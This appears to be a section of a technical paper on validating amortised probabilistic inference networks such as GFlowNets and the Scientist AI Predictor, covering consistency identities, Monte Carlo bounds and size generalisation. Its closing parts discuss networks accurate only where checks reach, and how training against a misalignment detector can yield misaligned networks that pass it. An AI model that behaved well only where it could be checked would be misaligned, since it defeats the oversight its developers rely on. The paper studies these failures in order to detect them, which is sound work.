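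The evidence for that advantage is weak. On nine nodes, the three scores for ranking true arrows above absent ones were 0.53, 0.56 and 0.57, with error margins of 0.05 to 0.13, where guessing would score 0.5. On 13 nodes they were 0.56, 0.55 and 0.57. Malek and colleagues scored the methods against the graph that generated the data, which even the exact posterior might not recover. Comparing the methods with the exact posterior, which is still feasible to compute for 13 nodes, would have shown whether the low scores came from the networks or the data.

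Their experiments on grids are more informative because the target distribution is known exactly. The network starts in one corner and moves one step at a time, and nearly all the reward lies in separate peaks near the corners, 16 of them in a four-dimensional grid. Malek and colleagues appear to average the error they report over the grid's cells, so larger grids get smaller figures even if the sampler is no better. Multiplying the reported error by the number of cells and halving the result gives the total variation.

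| Cells | Published error, on-policy | Total variation, on-policy | Total variation, loss-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.000113 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 4,096 | 0.000417 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 65,536 | 0.0000286 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

On the smallest grid, on-policy training was as accurate as the loss-guided method. On the largest, its total variation was 15/16, which is what a sampler would get if it found one peak and missed the other fifteen. But the published error for the largest grid is a quarter of the error for the smallest. The same is true of the two-dimensional grids, which have four peaks: the published on-policy error falls by a factor of 20 between the smallest and the largest, while the total variation stays at 0.75, which is what a sampler would get if it found only one peak.

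Malek and colleagues explain this kind of failure with a chain of states. At each state the network either stops or moves on, and only the two ends have high rewards. A test on a five-state chain would not show the problem, because an untrained network that moves on with probability one half reaches the far end about once in 16 attempts. On a 100-state chain, the chance is about 10⁻³⁰. Training makes the far end harder to find, because the network learns that stopping at the start gives a high reward. In their experiment, on-policy training took about 190,000 attempts to find the far end. Until then, a network that had learned everything it had seen would stop at the start with probability 0.51 instead of the correct 0.34.

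The number of hypotheses can matter more than the number of variables. Shreshtth and colleagues trained two network designs for unordered data, Deep Sets and the Set Transformer, on regression tasks with 20 coefficients and 10 to 30 observations. In each task, the coefficient vector was one of K fixed vectors. The researchers compared the networks with ridge regression, a standard method that does not use the fixed vectors.

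| Number of vectors K | Squared error, Deep Sets | Squared error, Set Transformer | Squared error, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 6.24 | 2.37 | 4.8 |

With 50 vectors, Deep Sets did worse than ridge regression, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true coefficients only 32 per cent of the time. The exact posterior is easy to compute because it needs only K likelihoods. The vectors are so far apart that ten observations would almost always identify the right one, so the exact method's error would be close to zero for all three values of K. Shreshtth and colleagues say that the networks continued to generalise with 50 vectors. The networks did still use some of the shared structure, but their estimates were far from correct even though the problem is easy.

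### Running the same weights on larger problems

A network could be accurate at every problem size if it had learned a procedure that does not depend on size. Some designs make this possible. For example, a graph neural network repeats the same calculation at every node, and in each round the nodes exchange messages with their neighbours, so the same weights can run on a graph of any size.

That does not guarantee the right answer. If the network runs for four rounds, information travels four steps, which is enough to reach every variable on a ring of up to nine. Suppose such a network is exact on all these rings. A researcher then uses it on a ring of 40, with one variable fixed at +1, to estimate the probability that the opposite variable, 20 steps away, is also +1. No message gets that far, so the network can only output 0.5. This is nearly right when J = 1, where the exact probability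 is 0.504, but far off when J = 3, where it is 0.998. The researcher can't tell from the small tests which case she is in unless she also considers how far influence travels. She could run more rounds on larger rings, but the network would not have been trained with that many.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, consider programs that read a string of zeros and ones and answer yes or no. Their learner sees the correct answer for every string up to a given length and returns the simplest program that fits those answers. They ask how large that length must be for the program to be right about all longer strings too.

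The clearest result concerns finite automata, which read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. If two automata with at most c states ever disagree, they disagree on some string of length 2c − 2 or less, so checking strings up to that length is enough to tell them apart. For example, an automaton that checks whether the number of wet mornings so far is divisible by three needs three states, so its answers for the 31 sequences of up to four mornings, counting the empty one, determine its answers for all longer ones.

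The guarantee depends on knowing that the learned automaton is small. An automaton with k + 2 states can accept every string up to length k and reject every longer one, so tests up to length k can't distinguish it from an automaton that accepts every string. Even a modest limit on the number of states can require a lot of testing. With a limit of 20 states, the tests must cover all strings up to length 38, and there are about 550 billion of them.

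A similar rule holds for likelihoods. The forward algorithm for a hidden Markov model with K states keeps K numbers and updates them by a fixed linear rule. Running two such models side by side takes 2K numbers, and it follows from linear algebra that if the models agree on the likelihood of every sequence of length up to 2K − 1, they agree on all longer sequences too. For the two-state weather model, a network that used any two-state recursion of this kind and gave the exact likelihoods of all 14 sequences of up to three mornings would therefore be exact for every sequence.

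A researcher could not apply this directly to a trained network. She would have to show that the network uses such a recursion, which she cannot do from its outputs on short sequences. The likelihoods would also have to match exactly. A network with slightly wrong transition probabilities might be off by 0.001 after three mornings, and this error could grow with every further morning.

Transformers do not have a fixed number of states, so theorists describe them with C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting. The leading hypothesis, according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche and Jiang, 2026), is that transformers generalise to longer inputs on a task if and only if a C-RASP program can solve it. Chen and colleagues found upper limits on the necessary length for two restricted kinds of program. For one-layer programs, it grows at most with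 the square of the precision of the program's numbers. For two-layer programs, it is at most a power of the precision, and the exponent grows with the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier symbols it uses.

They also proved that for some classes nobody can compute a sufficient length. With a formula for it, one could decide whether any two programs were equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length. By a known theorem, no algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets. Each grammar still has some sufficient length, but no formula gives an upper limit on that length from the grammar's size.

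*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) extends this negative result to C-RASP as a whole, where the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. It also gives a computable limit on that length for a smaller class, the positive fragment of C-RASP, which can express exactly what fixed-precision transformers can. The limit is exponential in the program's size, so the guarantee would rarely help with an actual test. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers generalise well to longer strings in experiments on this class, which suggests that the worst case may be uncommon. Zetzsche and Jiang show that the limit becomes polynomial if one measures the strings in compressed form, so that a long repetitive string counts as short.

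These theorems support the idea that small tests can be enough, but only when the complexity of what the network has learned is limited and the learner finds the simplest program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary gradient-based training may behave differently. The theorems also cover only yes-or-no answers, so they don't apply to a posterior estimator that is nearly right on short inputs.

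### Theories that are costly to evaluate

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to be biased against theories that take a lot of computation to evaluate. This bias also depends on the size of the system being modeled, even if the network applies the same procedure to every theory. They say that simulations based on quantum physics may work for small systems, but that the network's approximate posterior would shift toward chemistry for larger systems and toward biology for still larger ones.

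This preference can conflict with the prior. The equations of quantum physics take few bits to write down, so a prior that favours short theories gives them a relatively high probability, but their implications are hard to work out. A check on small molecules could therefore find that the network assigns quantum physics the correct posterior probability, but fail to show that the same network would reject it for large molecules.

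A simplified calculation shows how suddenly this could happen. Suppose two theories have equal priors and equal exact likelihoods, so each should have a posterior probability of 0.5. One theory has no unobserved facts, and the network evaluates it correctly. The other has some unobserved yes-or-no facts, and its likelihood is a sum over all their combinations, each contributing equally. The network has only enough compute to account for 1,000 combinations.

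| Unobserved facts | Combinations | Share accounted for | Posterior given to the detailed theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.1% | 0.001 |

An exact check on problems with up to ten unobserved facts would find an error of less than 0.01. With fifteen, the network would give almost no probability to a theory that is as good as its rival. Real networks do not have such a sharp limit, because they can learn patterns that cover many combinations at once. The error could also stay small on larger problems if a few combinations contributed most of the likelihood and were easy to find. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with theories for which those combinations are hard to find.

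To check whether a network is biased for or against theories that require more computation for inference, a researcher could construct pairs of theories with the same exact likelihood but different computation requirements, and measure how the error in log-likelihood changes with the amount of computation. If she finds no error in the largest instances she can check, she could repeat the test with a smaller network. In the table's example, a network that could account for only 30 combinations would start to fail at about five unobserved facts, well within the range of exact calculation. She would then know what the failure looks like, but would still have to estimate how large an instance the full-sized network could handle.

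## Using exact small cases to test answers on large ones

### Fixing one variable at a time

Nobody can compute Z for a problem with a hundred unobserved facts and no helpful structure, but a researcher can still check whether a network's answers to related problems are consistent. Fixing one fact to "yes" in one copy of the problem and "no" in another gives two problems with 99 unobserved facts each, and their normalising constants must add up to the original Z. In the lawn example, Z is 0.38, of which 0.23 comes from the cases with rain and 0.15 from those without. The 0.23 splits again into 0.05 with the sprinkler on and 0.18 with it off. Once every fact is fixed, no sum remains, and the weight is a product of a few known probabilities.

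A problem is *self-reducible* if one can solve it by solving smaller instances of the same problem. Lecture notes from MIT give the example of satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula has a solution if it has one with the first variable set to either true or false.

An equation such as 0.38 = 0.23 + 0.15 is a *consistency identity*. The weights of the fully fixed cases determine Z for every instance with one free variable, those values determine Z for every instance with two, and so on. A network that is correct on every fully fixed case and satisfies the identity everywhere is therefore exact at every size.

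Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, used self-reducibility to connect counting a problem's solutions with drawing one at random. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Approx. Counting ⇐⇒ Approx. Sampling* credit them with proving that an efficient approximate method for either task gives one for the other.

The ring of four magnets with J = 1 shows how this works when solutions have weights and the count becomes Z. Configurations with the first magnet at +1 make up half of Z. Within that half, the second magnet is also at +1 for 95.0 per cent of the weight. With the earlier magnets fixed at +1, the share is 96.5 per cent for the third magnet and 98.2 per cent for the fourth. Someone who knows Z for every partly fixed ring can calculate such probabilities and use them to set the magnets one at a time, which produces an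 exact sample. If only a sampler is available, it can be used to estimate the four shares, whose product is 0.450, the probability that every magnet is at +1. That configuration has weight 54.598, so Z is 54.598 / 0.450, or about 121.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed a software testing method that can use the same kind of equation. A *program checker* tests a program's answer to one input by also running the program on other inputs. It must accept a correct program and, with high probability, reject a wrong answer. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) describes this as a way to gain confidence in software one input at a time, without verifying the whole program.

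Suppose a program reports that a formula has a solution. The checker sets the first variable to true and then to false, runs the program on the two resulting formulas, and repeats the process on one that the program reports as satisfiable. If the original report was false, the checker will reach either a formula for which both settings of the next variable are reported as unsatisfiable, or a complete assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula. A false report of "unsatisfiable" is harder to catch, because the contradiction lies somewhere on the route to a solution, and the checker would have to find that route.

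Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to correct some programs. Suppose a program meant to multiply whole numbers by a fixed constant in modular arithmetic is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. To find the answer for x, one picks a random r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so the answer is right at least 98 per cent of the time, even if the program always fails on x. This would be very useful for amortised networks, but a typical likelihood has no known equation linking an instance to random instances of the same size, so the check has to use smaller instances.

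### How small errors add up

A trained network will satisfy the identity only approximately. The *imbalance* at an instance is the log of the network's estimate for the whole minus the log of the sum of its estimates for the two parts. Suppose no imbalance exceeds ε in absolute value and the network is exact when every variable is fixed.

With one free variable, both parts are exact, so the estimate is right to within a factor of exp(ε). With two, each part is right to within a factor of exp(ε), and so is their sum. The imbalance between the whole and that sum can add another factor of exp(ε), so the estimate is right to within exp(2ε). By the same argument, the error in log Z with n free variables is at most nε. If the log estimates for the fully fixed cases are off by up to b, the bound becomes b + nε.

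With ε = 0.01, the estimate of Z could be wrong by a factor of 1.22 after 20 steps and 7.4 after 200. These are worst cases, in which every imbalance has the same sign. If the signs were random and independent, the imbalances over 200 steps would typically add up to about 0.14, making the estimate wrong by a factor of about 1.15.

The bound limits how an estimator can be accurate on small instances but wrong on large ones. Suppose it is exact on all instances with up to k free variables, but its log Z is off by D on a larger instance. Then the imbalances on at least one route down to size k must add up to D or more in absolute value. If the estimator suddenly goes wrong at size k + 1, one check of the identity there reveals the whole error and takes three runs of the network. If no imbalance exceeds ε, an error of D needs at least D/ε steps to build up. In the guardrail example, the network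 underestimated a likelihood by a factor of 100, so D is 4.6. With ε = 0.01, an estimator that is exact up to 20 free variables could not be that far wrong on any instance with fewer than about 480.

An instance is small here if it has few free variables, even if the network's input is large. Fixing 30 magnets in a ring of 40 leaves ten free, but the input still describes all 40. A network that is exact on ordinary rings of ten may never have received an input like this, so the researcher's exact comparisons should also include large instances with most variables fixed. These take no more computation than ordinary rings of ten, since ten free magnets always mean 1,024 terms.

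### Balance conditions in GFlowNets

GFlowNet training enforces identities of this kind. *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022) describes *flow matching* as two conditions. The flow into every partly built object must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into every finished object must equal its reward. The water in the lawn example satisfies both. The rewards are the base cases because one can compute them directly. *Detailed balance* applies the same idea to single steps, and trajectory balance to complete routes.

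Zero loss on every route guarantees the target distribution only if the base cases are correct. Da Silva and colleagues studied two variants that don't tie the final flows to the rewards. In these, a network with zero loss samples each object in proportion to its reward times an arbitrary factor. If that factor were 2 for every explanation with rain and 1 for the others, the lawn network would give rain a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.61. Likewise, if the rewards contain likelihoods estimated by another network, zero loss guarantees only that the GFlowNet matches those estimates.

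The conditions also have to hold on each route separately. *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows that for any fixed network, however inaccurate, the partly built objects can be given values that satisfy the balance equations on average over the network's own routes. The value at the start is log Z minus the divergence between the network's distribution over routes and the target's. For the faulty lawn network, this divergence is 0.024, so the starting value corresponds to a Z of 0.371 instead of 0.38. The average imbalance is then zero, but the route that adds "rain" and then "sprinkler" has an imbalance of +0.39, and the reverse order has −0.47. A test should therefore square the imbalances or look at the largest ones.

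*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound for networks whose loss is not zero. If the trajectory-balance imbalance is at most c on every route, the total variation distance from the target is at most 1 − exp(−2c), which is 0.02 for c = 0.01. If c limits only the imbalance at each step, the bound for routes of up to L steps is 1 − exp(−2Lc). With c = 0.01, that is 0.33 for 20 steps and 0.98 for 200, so the bound is almost uninformative for long routes.

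A large imbalance can occur even when the distribution as a whole is nearly correct. Lei and colleagues analyse a branching tree in which the network gives one finished object far too little flow. If the tree has ten levels of three-way branches, it has 59,049 finished objects. When the network gives one of them a millionth of its proper share, the squared imbalance for that object is 191, but the total variation is only about 0.00002. The large imbalance correctly indicates that the network almost never returns this object, though whether that matters depends on the question being studied.

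In practice researchers measure only an average over sampled routes. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* proves what such an average implies. The log ratio between a route's probability under the network and under the target equals the sum of the imbalances along it, plus a constant that is the same for all routes. Adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions cancels the constant. For trajectory balance, combining the proof with Pinsker's inequality gives

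total variation ≤ ½ × √C × r,

where r is the root-mean-square imbalance over the sampled routes and C is a coverage factor. To find C, one would take each route's share of the total mismatch between the network and the target, divide it by the probability of sampling that route, and keep the largest result.

If each route is sampled in proportion to its share of the mismatch, C is 1, and r = 0.01 guarantees a total variation of at most 0.005. If one badly mismatched route is sampled 10,000 times less often than its share of the mismatch, the limit rises to 0.5. If such a route is never sampled, C is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. A researcher cannot calculate C on a large problem without knowing where the network is wrong. In *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, Yu (2025) finds a similar dependence in training, where the number of routes needed grows with the largest ratio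 between a route's target probability and its sampling probability. Yu's loss functions differ from the ones in common use, so the exact rates may not carry over.

Some imbalances remain no matter how long the network is trained. Da Silva and colleagues show that a standard graph neural network sometimes cannot distinguish two places where it could add an arrow or link, even though the resulting graphs differ, so it must give both the same probability. In their experiment, one graph should have had probability 0.1 and the other 0.9, but the network gave each 0.5 throughout training. A balance check would detect this error on a graph of any size.

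The same identities can also help build a network. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) trains several GFlowNets in parallel on smaller parts of a problem, then trains another to divide the flow among them. If the parts are small enough to enumerate, a researcher could check each part's network exactly and would need other tests only for the division of flow.

### Errors that these checks miss

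Fixing forty yes-or-no variables one at a time in a set order gives about a trillion possible partly fixed instances, so a researcher can check only a sample. The easiest way to choose the sample is to fix each variable to a value drawn from the network, but this will rarely reach an explanation to which the network wrongly gives almost no probability.

Suppose the explanations form two families with equal total weight, and the network gives the second family a millionth of the flow it should have. The estimate of Z is then about half the correct value. The identity still holds at the start, because the estimates for the two families add up to the estimate for the whole. The imbalances are inside the second family, where the estimates are a million times too low but the finished explanations have their correct weights. The network enters this family about once in a million draws, so a test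 of 10,000 routes would miss it 99 per cent of the time and find no error.

In an experiment by Lei and colleagues, trajectory balance showed the same single-peak failure as in the grids of Malek and colleagues. On a four-dimensional grid with about a million cells and 16 equal peaks, it had a total variation of 0.94 in all five runs. The loss spiked most on a smaller grid of 65,536 cells. Lei and colleagues explain that the network rarely sampled routes to different peaks on the larger grid, which reduced the spikes. Anyone judging by the stability of the loss could have concluded that training had gone better on the larger grid.

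As with the satisfiability checker, errors in one direction are easier to catch. Suppose the network fixes variables in a set order and chooses each value in proportion to its estimates for the two parts. Let S be the sum of the imbalances along a route. Applying the definition of the imbalance at every step gives two equations:

estimated Z / exact Z = average of exp(S) over draws from the exact posterior,

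exact Z / estimated Z = average of exp(−S) over draws from the network.

Suppose that in the lawn example the network estimates 0.25 for rain, 0.15 for no rain and 0.40 for the whole. The only imbalance is at "rain", where the two parts add up to 0.23 instead of 0.25. The first average is 0.605 × 0.25/0.23 + 0.395 × 1 = 1.053, which is 0.40 / 0.38.

If the estimate of Z is 100 times too high, the second equation implies that S is at least 2.3 on at least 90 per cent of the network's own draws, so a handful of draws will reveal the error. If the estimate is 100 times too low, the first equation implies that S is −2.3 or below on at least 90 per cent of draws from the exact posterior, but it guarantees nothing about the network's own draws. Bengio and colleagues expect a bias against computationally demanding theories. This bias is an underestimate, so the network's own samples may not show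 it.

Choosing routes by coin flips would help in the example with two families, since half the routes would enter the second family. But if a few configurations out of a trillion hold nearly all of that family's weight, coin flips will miss them too.

Lei and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee that uses draws from both the target and the network. If m routes from the target and n from the network all have imbalances of at most c, then with confidence 1 − 2α the total variation is at most

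exp(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

With c = 0.05 and 1,000 routes of each kind, this gives 0.11 at 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of objects. Getting draws from the target is difficult. There are 268 million RNA sequences of length 14, so Lei and colleagues used the 10,000 best sequences found so far in place of the full target. The guarantee then covers only the relative probabilities of those sequences. They note that it extends to the full problem if the remaining sequences have little total reward and the network's estimate of Z matches the reward captured. But the total reward of the remaining sequences is unknown, and a network that had missed a whole family of good sequences could also pass the test on Z.

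The subset test that da Silva and colleagues propose has a similar limitation. They prove a bound on the gap between the test's score and the true total variation, but the bound contains the number of objects divided by the subset size, a factor of about two million for the RNA problem with subsets of 128 sequences. The high correlations they measured are evidence that the test works on problems like theirs, but the theorem gives little assurance for a much larger one.

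A network can also satisfy every identity and still be wrong. Suppose it has learned a prior of 0.5 for rain instead of 0.25. Its weights are 0.46 for rain and 0.10 for no rain, so its Z is 0.56 and its posterior probability of rain is 0.82 instead of 0.61. All the sums are correct, and the error shows up only in cases where every variable is fixed. For "rain and sprinkler", the network gives 0.10, but the correct prior times the likelihood is 0.05. This comparison takes little computation even on very large problems, so there is no reason to leave it out.

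The probabilities that the Scientist AI Predictor gives to statements should satisfy identities too. For instance, the probability of A should equal the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". But there is always another unobserved fact on which to split a statement in ordinary language, so repeated splitting may never reach a case whose probability anyone can compute. Such checks can find contradictions between the Predictor's answers, but they can't show that consistent answers are correct.

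### Simulated data

A researcher can get an exact posterior draw for a large problem by generating the data herself. She draws the unobserved facts from the prior, then simulates data from them. The facts she drew are an exact sample from the posterior given those data, because drawing the facts first and then the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then the facts from their posterior. She gives the network only the data and keeps the facts to check its answer.

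She can now follow the route to those facts and compute S. If the network has underestimated Z by a factor of 100, S will be −2.3 or lower with at least 90 per cent probability. This works even if the network would never have found the route itself.

If a likelihood estimator does not build anything step by step, a researcher can still compare its estimate with a single term of the exact sum. That term is the joint probability of the data and the unobserved facts that the simulation used to generate them. All the terms are positive, so this one can never exceed the likelihood. Suppose a theory has a hundred unobserved facts and one combination of them contributes 60 per cent of the likelihood. Given the data, the simulation used that combination with probability 0.6. If it did, that term alone shows that an estimate 100 times too low is wrong. This check suits the detailed theories that worry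 Bengio and colleagues, but it is much less useful when the likelihood is spread over billions of combinations, because each term is then a tiny fraction of it.

*Bidirectional Monte Carlo* uses the known draw to bound a marginal likelihood Z from below and above. The method works with any sampler whose probabilities can be computed, and it divides each explanation's weight by its probability under that sampler. The average log of this ratio is at most log Z over the sampler's own draws and at least log Z over exact posterior draws. With the faulty lawn network as the sampler, the two averages correspond to bounds of 0.375 and 0.385 on Z, which is 0.380. The gap between the log bounds is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the sampler and the posterior, so a narrow gap also means that the sampler is accurate.

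On a large problem, a simple sampler would give bounds too far apart to be useful. Bidirectional Monte Carlo therefore uses a series of intermediate distributions between the prior and the posterior. A chain that starts from a prior draw and moves towards the posterior gives the lower bound. A chain that starts from the known posterior draw and moves back towards the prior gives the upper bound. Adding intermediate steps generally narrows the gap but requires more computation. The bounds hold on average, but a single run can violate one of them by chance. The run has at most a one in 20 chance of doing so by more than a factor of 20. A factor of 20 is about 3 in log terms, which is small if the network's log-likelihood is off by hundreds.

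The upper bound is available only for data simulated from the theory under test. If the researcher simulates data from theory A and wants to compare A with theory B, she has an exact draw for A's unobserved facts but not for B's. She can still put a lower bound on B's likelihood, but without an upper bound she can't rule out an underestimate. With real data, she has no exact draw for any theory, and the data may also differ from anything the simulator produces.

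### Large problems with a known answer

Some large problems, such as a ring of a thousand magnets, can be solved exactly because of their structure. If a network is accurate on these, its errors do not simply grow with the number of variables. But the researcher chose rings because they allow shortcuts, and the network may have learned one that does not help when the interactions are dense.

One way to make these tests less specialized is to combine small problems that have been solved exactly. If two groups of variables do not interact, the normalizing constant Z of the whole is the product of the two groups' constants. A researcher can therefore join ten solved problems of 20 variables each into one with 200 variables, shuffle the variables' labels and compare the network's answer with the exact one. This would expose a network that fails whenever the input is long, but not one that fails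 when many variables interact.

She can also add weak links to a problem she can solve exactly. A new interaction of strength δ between two magnets multiplies the weight of each configuration by exp(δ) or exp(−δ), so it changes log Z by at most |δ|. For the ring of a thousand magnets with J = 1, log Z is 1,126.9. After she adds 50 links of strength 0.01 between random pairs, log Z must lie within 0.5 of that value, even though the new problem may be too hard to solve exactly. With 50 links of strength 1, the interval would be 100 wide, and only an estimate with a very large error would fall outside it.

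### Slow sampling on a few cases

For problems without these structures, a researcher can run a slow conventional sampler on a few large instances and compare its results with the network's. Of these methods, only this one can give an approximate reference posterior for real data on a hard problem. It is also the least reliable, because a long chain can miss a family of explanations as easily as a network can.

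The researcher can first test the sampler on simulated data by starting one chain from the facts that generated the data and others from random points. The first chain starts from an exact draw from the posterior, so it needs no burn-in. If the other chains settle on different explanations, the sampler is unreliable on this kind of problem, and its agreement with the network on real data would be weak evidence that the network is accurate.

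A sampler gives probabilities of explanations but not Z. To estimate Z, a researcher can use the method from the ring of four, fixing one variable at a time at its more common value, sampling again after each step, and multiplying the shares of samples that had those values. With 10,000 independent samples per step, each share has a relative error of at most about 1 per cent. For 200 variables this takes two million samples, and the random errors add up to about 0.14 in log Z. That is accurate enough to detect an underestimate by a factor of 100, but not to decide between theories whose likelihoods differ by 10 per cent.

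The slow runs take so long that she can test only a limited number of instances, and passing on 20 or so is weak evidence about the overall failure rate. These runs are therefore most useful on instances where faster checks have already raised a doubt, such as those with large imbalances. She should also include some random instances, since a network can have small imbalances on every route she samples and still be wrong.

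## How an estimator could be accurate only where it can be checked

### Two estimators that pass the same checks

A network could give the exact normalising constant for every problem that anyone can solve and still be wrong on the others. For any set of checkable instances, one can define an estimator that returns the exact answer on every instance in the set and any number outside it, such as a hundredth of the correct value. An estimator is *selectively accurate* if it is right on the instances that people can check and wrong on others, whatever the cause. Comparing such an estimator with exact answers cannot reveal its errors, but identities linking problems of different sizes may.

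Say a researcher thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her network is selectively accurate and a 99 per cent chance that it is accurate everywhere. Either kind would pass every exact check, so after 10,000 passes the probability of selective accuracy is

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01.

The checks are still useful, because they rule out networks that are inaccurate in general. Suppose she had started with a 60 per cent probability that the network is accurate everywhere, 1 per cent that it is accurate only where it can be checked, and 39 per cent that it fails one check in 20. After 100 passes, these probabilities become 98.0, 1.6 and 0.4 per cent. She should now be much more confident in the network, but the odds of accuracy everywhere against selective accuracy are still 60 to 1.

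If each check had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling where the selectively accurate network is wrong, the network would have only about a 0.00005 probability of passing all 10,000 checks.

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) prove in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that graph networks can often implement an arbitrary rule of this kind. For example, a correct network can count the edges in a graph by adding up the number of neighbours of every node and halving the total. If no node in the small graphs has more than five neighbours, another network can use the right number for nodes with up to five neighbours and a wrong number for the rest. It will be exact on all the small graphs, but its error can be arbitrarily large on any graph that has a node with more than five neighbours.

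The theorem covers every numerical property of a graph that such a network can predict correctly. If each large graph contains a local pattern of connections that never occurs in the small ones, a network with at most three extra layers can be perfect on the small graphs and have an arbitrarily large error on all the large ones.

Designers can use the condition about local patterns to exclude some of these networks. Every magnet in a ring has two neighbours, however long the ring is, so a graph network computes the same value c at each magnet. If the network estimates log Z by summing these values, its estimate for a ring of n magnets must be n × c. With J = 1, a network like this that is exact on a ring of 25 is off by only 0.04 in log Z on a ring of a thousand. But if further layers process the sum, the network can be accurate on short rings and wrong on long ones, because the sum depends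 on the length of the ring.

A network doesn't need information about the test to be accurate only where it can be checked. Its input includes the number of unobserved variables and the connections between them, which largely determine whether anyone can compute the exact answer. Exact checks cover only problems where this is possible, so the checked problems, unlike a random sample, differ systematically from the rest. The network's accuracy also doesn't have to drop right at the limit of exact computation. If exact computation stops at 40 densely connected variables, a network that starts to fail at 60 will pass every check.

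### Too little capacity

A network with limited computation may be exact on small instances but only approximate on large ones. Bengio and colleagues expect this to cause a bias against computationally demanding theories. In their 2025 paper, they call the resulting error "computational uncertainty" because more computation would reduce it.

This suggests that we can test an estimator even on large instances, by keeping the instance the same and increasing the computation. Suppose the Scientist AI Predictor puts the probability of harm at 0.3 per cent when it answers directly and at 4 per cent after averaging over a thousand sets of statements from the Explainer. The direct answer was then probably limited by computation, and the averaged one may be too. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since the Explainer's statements could leave out the same explanations as the direct answer.

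Bengio and colleagues also propose putting a confidence interval around each probability and making the guardrail more cautious when the interval is wide. For example, if the interval ran from 0.1 to 5 per cent, a guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold could block the action even if the central estimate was 0.3 per cent. This is sensible, but researchers can check the intervals only on problems where they have exact answers, so the intervals could also be accurate only on those problems.

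### Gaps in the training data

Researchers can use exact answers to train a network as well as to check it. The training data then include only problems that can be solved exactly, and nothing in training corrects the network's answers on other problems.

Counting edges again shows what can go wrong. Suppose every node in every training graph has exactly three neighbours. The number of edges is then always 1.5 times the number of nodes, so counting nodes works as well as counting neighbours. A network that outputs

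a × (number of nodes) + b × (total number of neighbours)

fits all the training data if a + 3b = 1.5. Only a = 0 and b = 0.5 is correct for every graph, but gradient descent from a random starting point ends at the nearest solution, which will almost never be that one. Preferring the smallest squared weights does not help, because this gives a = 0.15 and b = 0.45. On a graph of 100 nodes with ten neighbours each, that network counts 465 edges instead of 500.

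Yehudai and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer network. When the training graphs have too little variety, the network reaches a solution that fails on other sizes with probability 1. In their experiments on artificial graphs, networks also tended to reach solutions that failed on large graphs with unfamiliar local patterns, even though a solution for all sizes existed. *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* (2021) also separates whether a model that works at every size exists from how well a trained model performs.

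*GraphUniverse* (2025) reports that three network designs learned to count triangles in graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, but only two stayed accurate on graphs of up to 700 nodes. The third, a standard message-passing network called GIN, did not. All three would have passed a test limited to the training sizes. The failure could be detected because triangles are easy to count exactly at any of these sizes. On another task, assigning nodes to communities, most designs lost only about 2 per cent of their accuracy on larger graphs, because each answer depended mainly on a node's immediate surroundings.

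To detect this kind of failure, a researcher can hold back some of the exact answers from training. She might train the network on problems with up to 15 variables and check it on problems with 16 to 25, and also hold back some patterns of connection at every size. If the network fails, she can find out why by retraining it on problems with at most 12 variables. If the failures then start at a smaller problem size, the training data are probably responsible. If that happens only when she makes the network smaller, the cause is more likely to be the network's capacity.

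Holding back answers makes the network worse than it would be if it had trained on them. Yehudai and colleagues partly got round this by training networks on small graphs with known answers and, at the same time, on large graphs without them, using an auxiliary task about local patterns. On real data sets, this raised accuracy on large graphs by an average of 4 per cent.

### Keeping the networks that pass

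Developers usually train many networks and keep the best. Suppose they train 100, each wrong on 10 per cent of instances, and test them all on the same 20 instances. About 12 will make no mistakes, because their errors lie outside the test set. If the developers select these networks, they will have chosen ones that are no better than the others, and each would make about two mistakes on 20 new instances.

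Testing on new instances that nobody has used to choose between networks would reveal this. The developers should also say how many networks they discarded, since a perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy if the network was the best of a hundred.

Selecting networks by a test is still much safer than training them to pass it. The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why with an example in which 10 per cent of networks are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of the aligned networks and 10 per cent of the misaligned ones. If the developers discard every network that fails and train another from scratch, half of those that pass will be aligned. If they add the test to the training objective instead, the share probably stays at 10 per cent, because the example assumes that a small change is enough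 to make a misaligned network pass.

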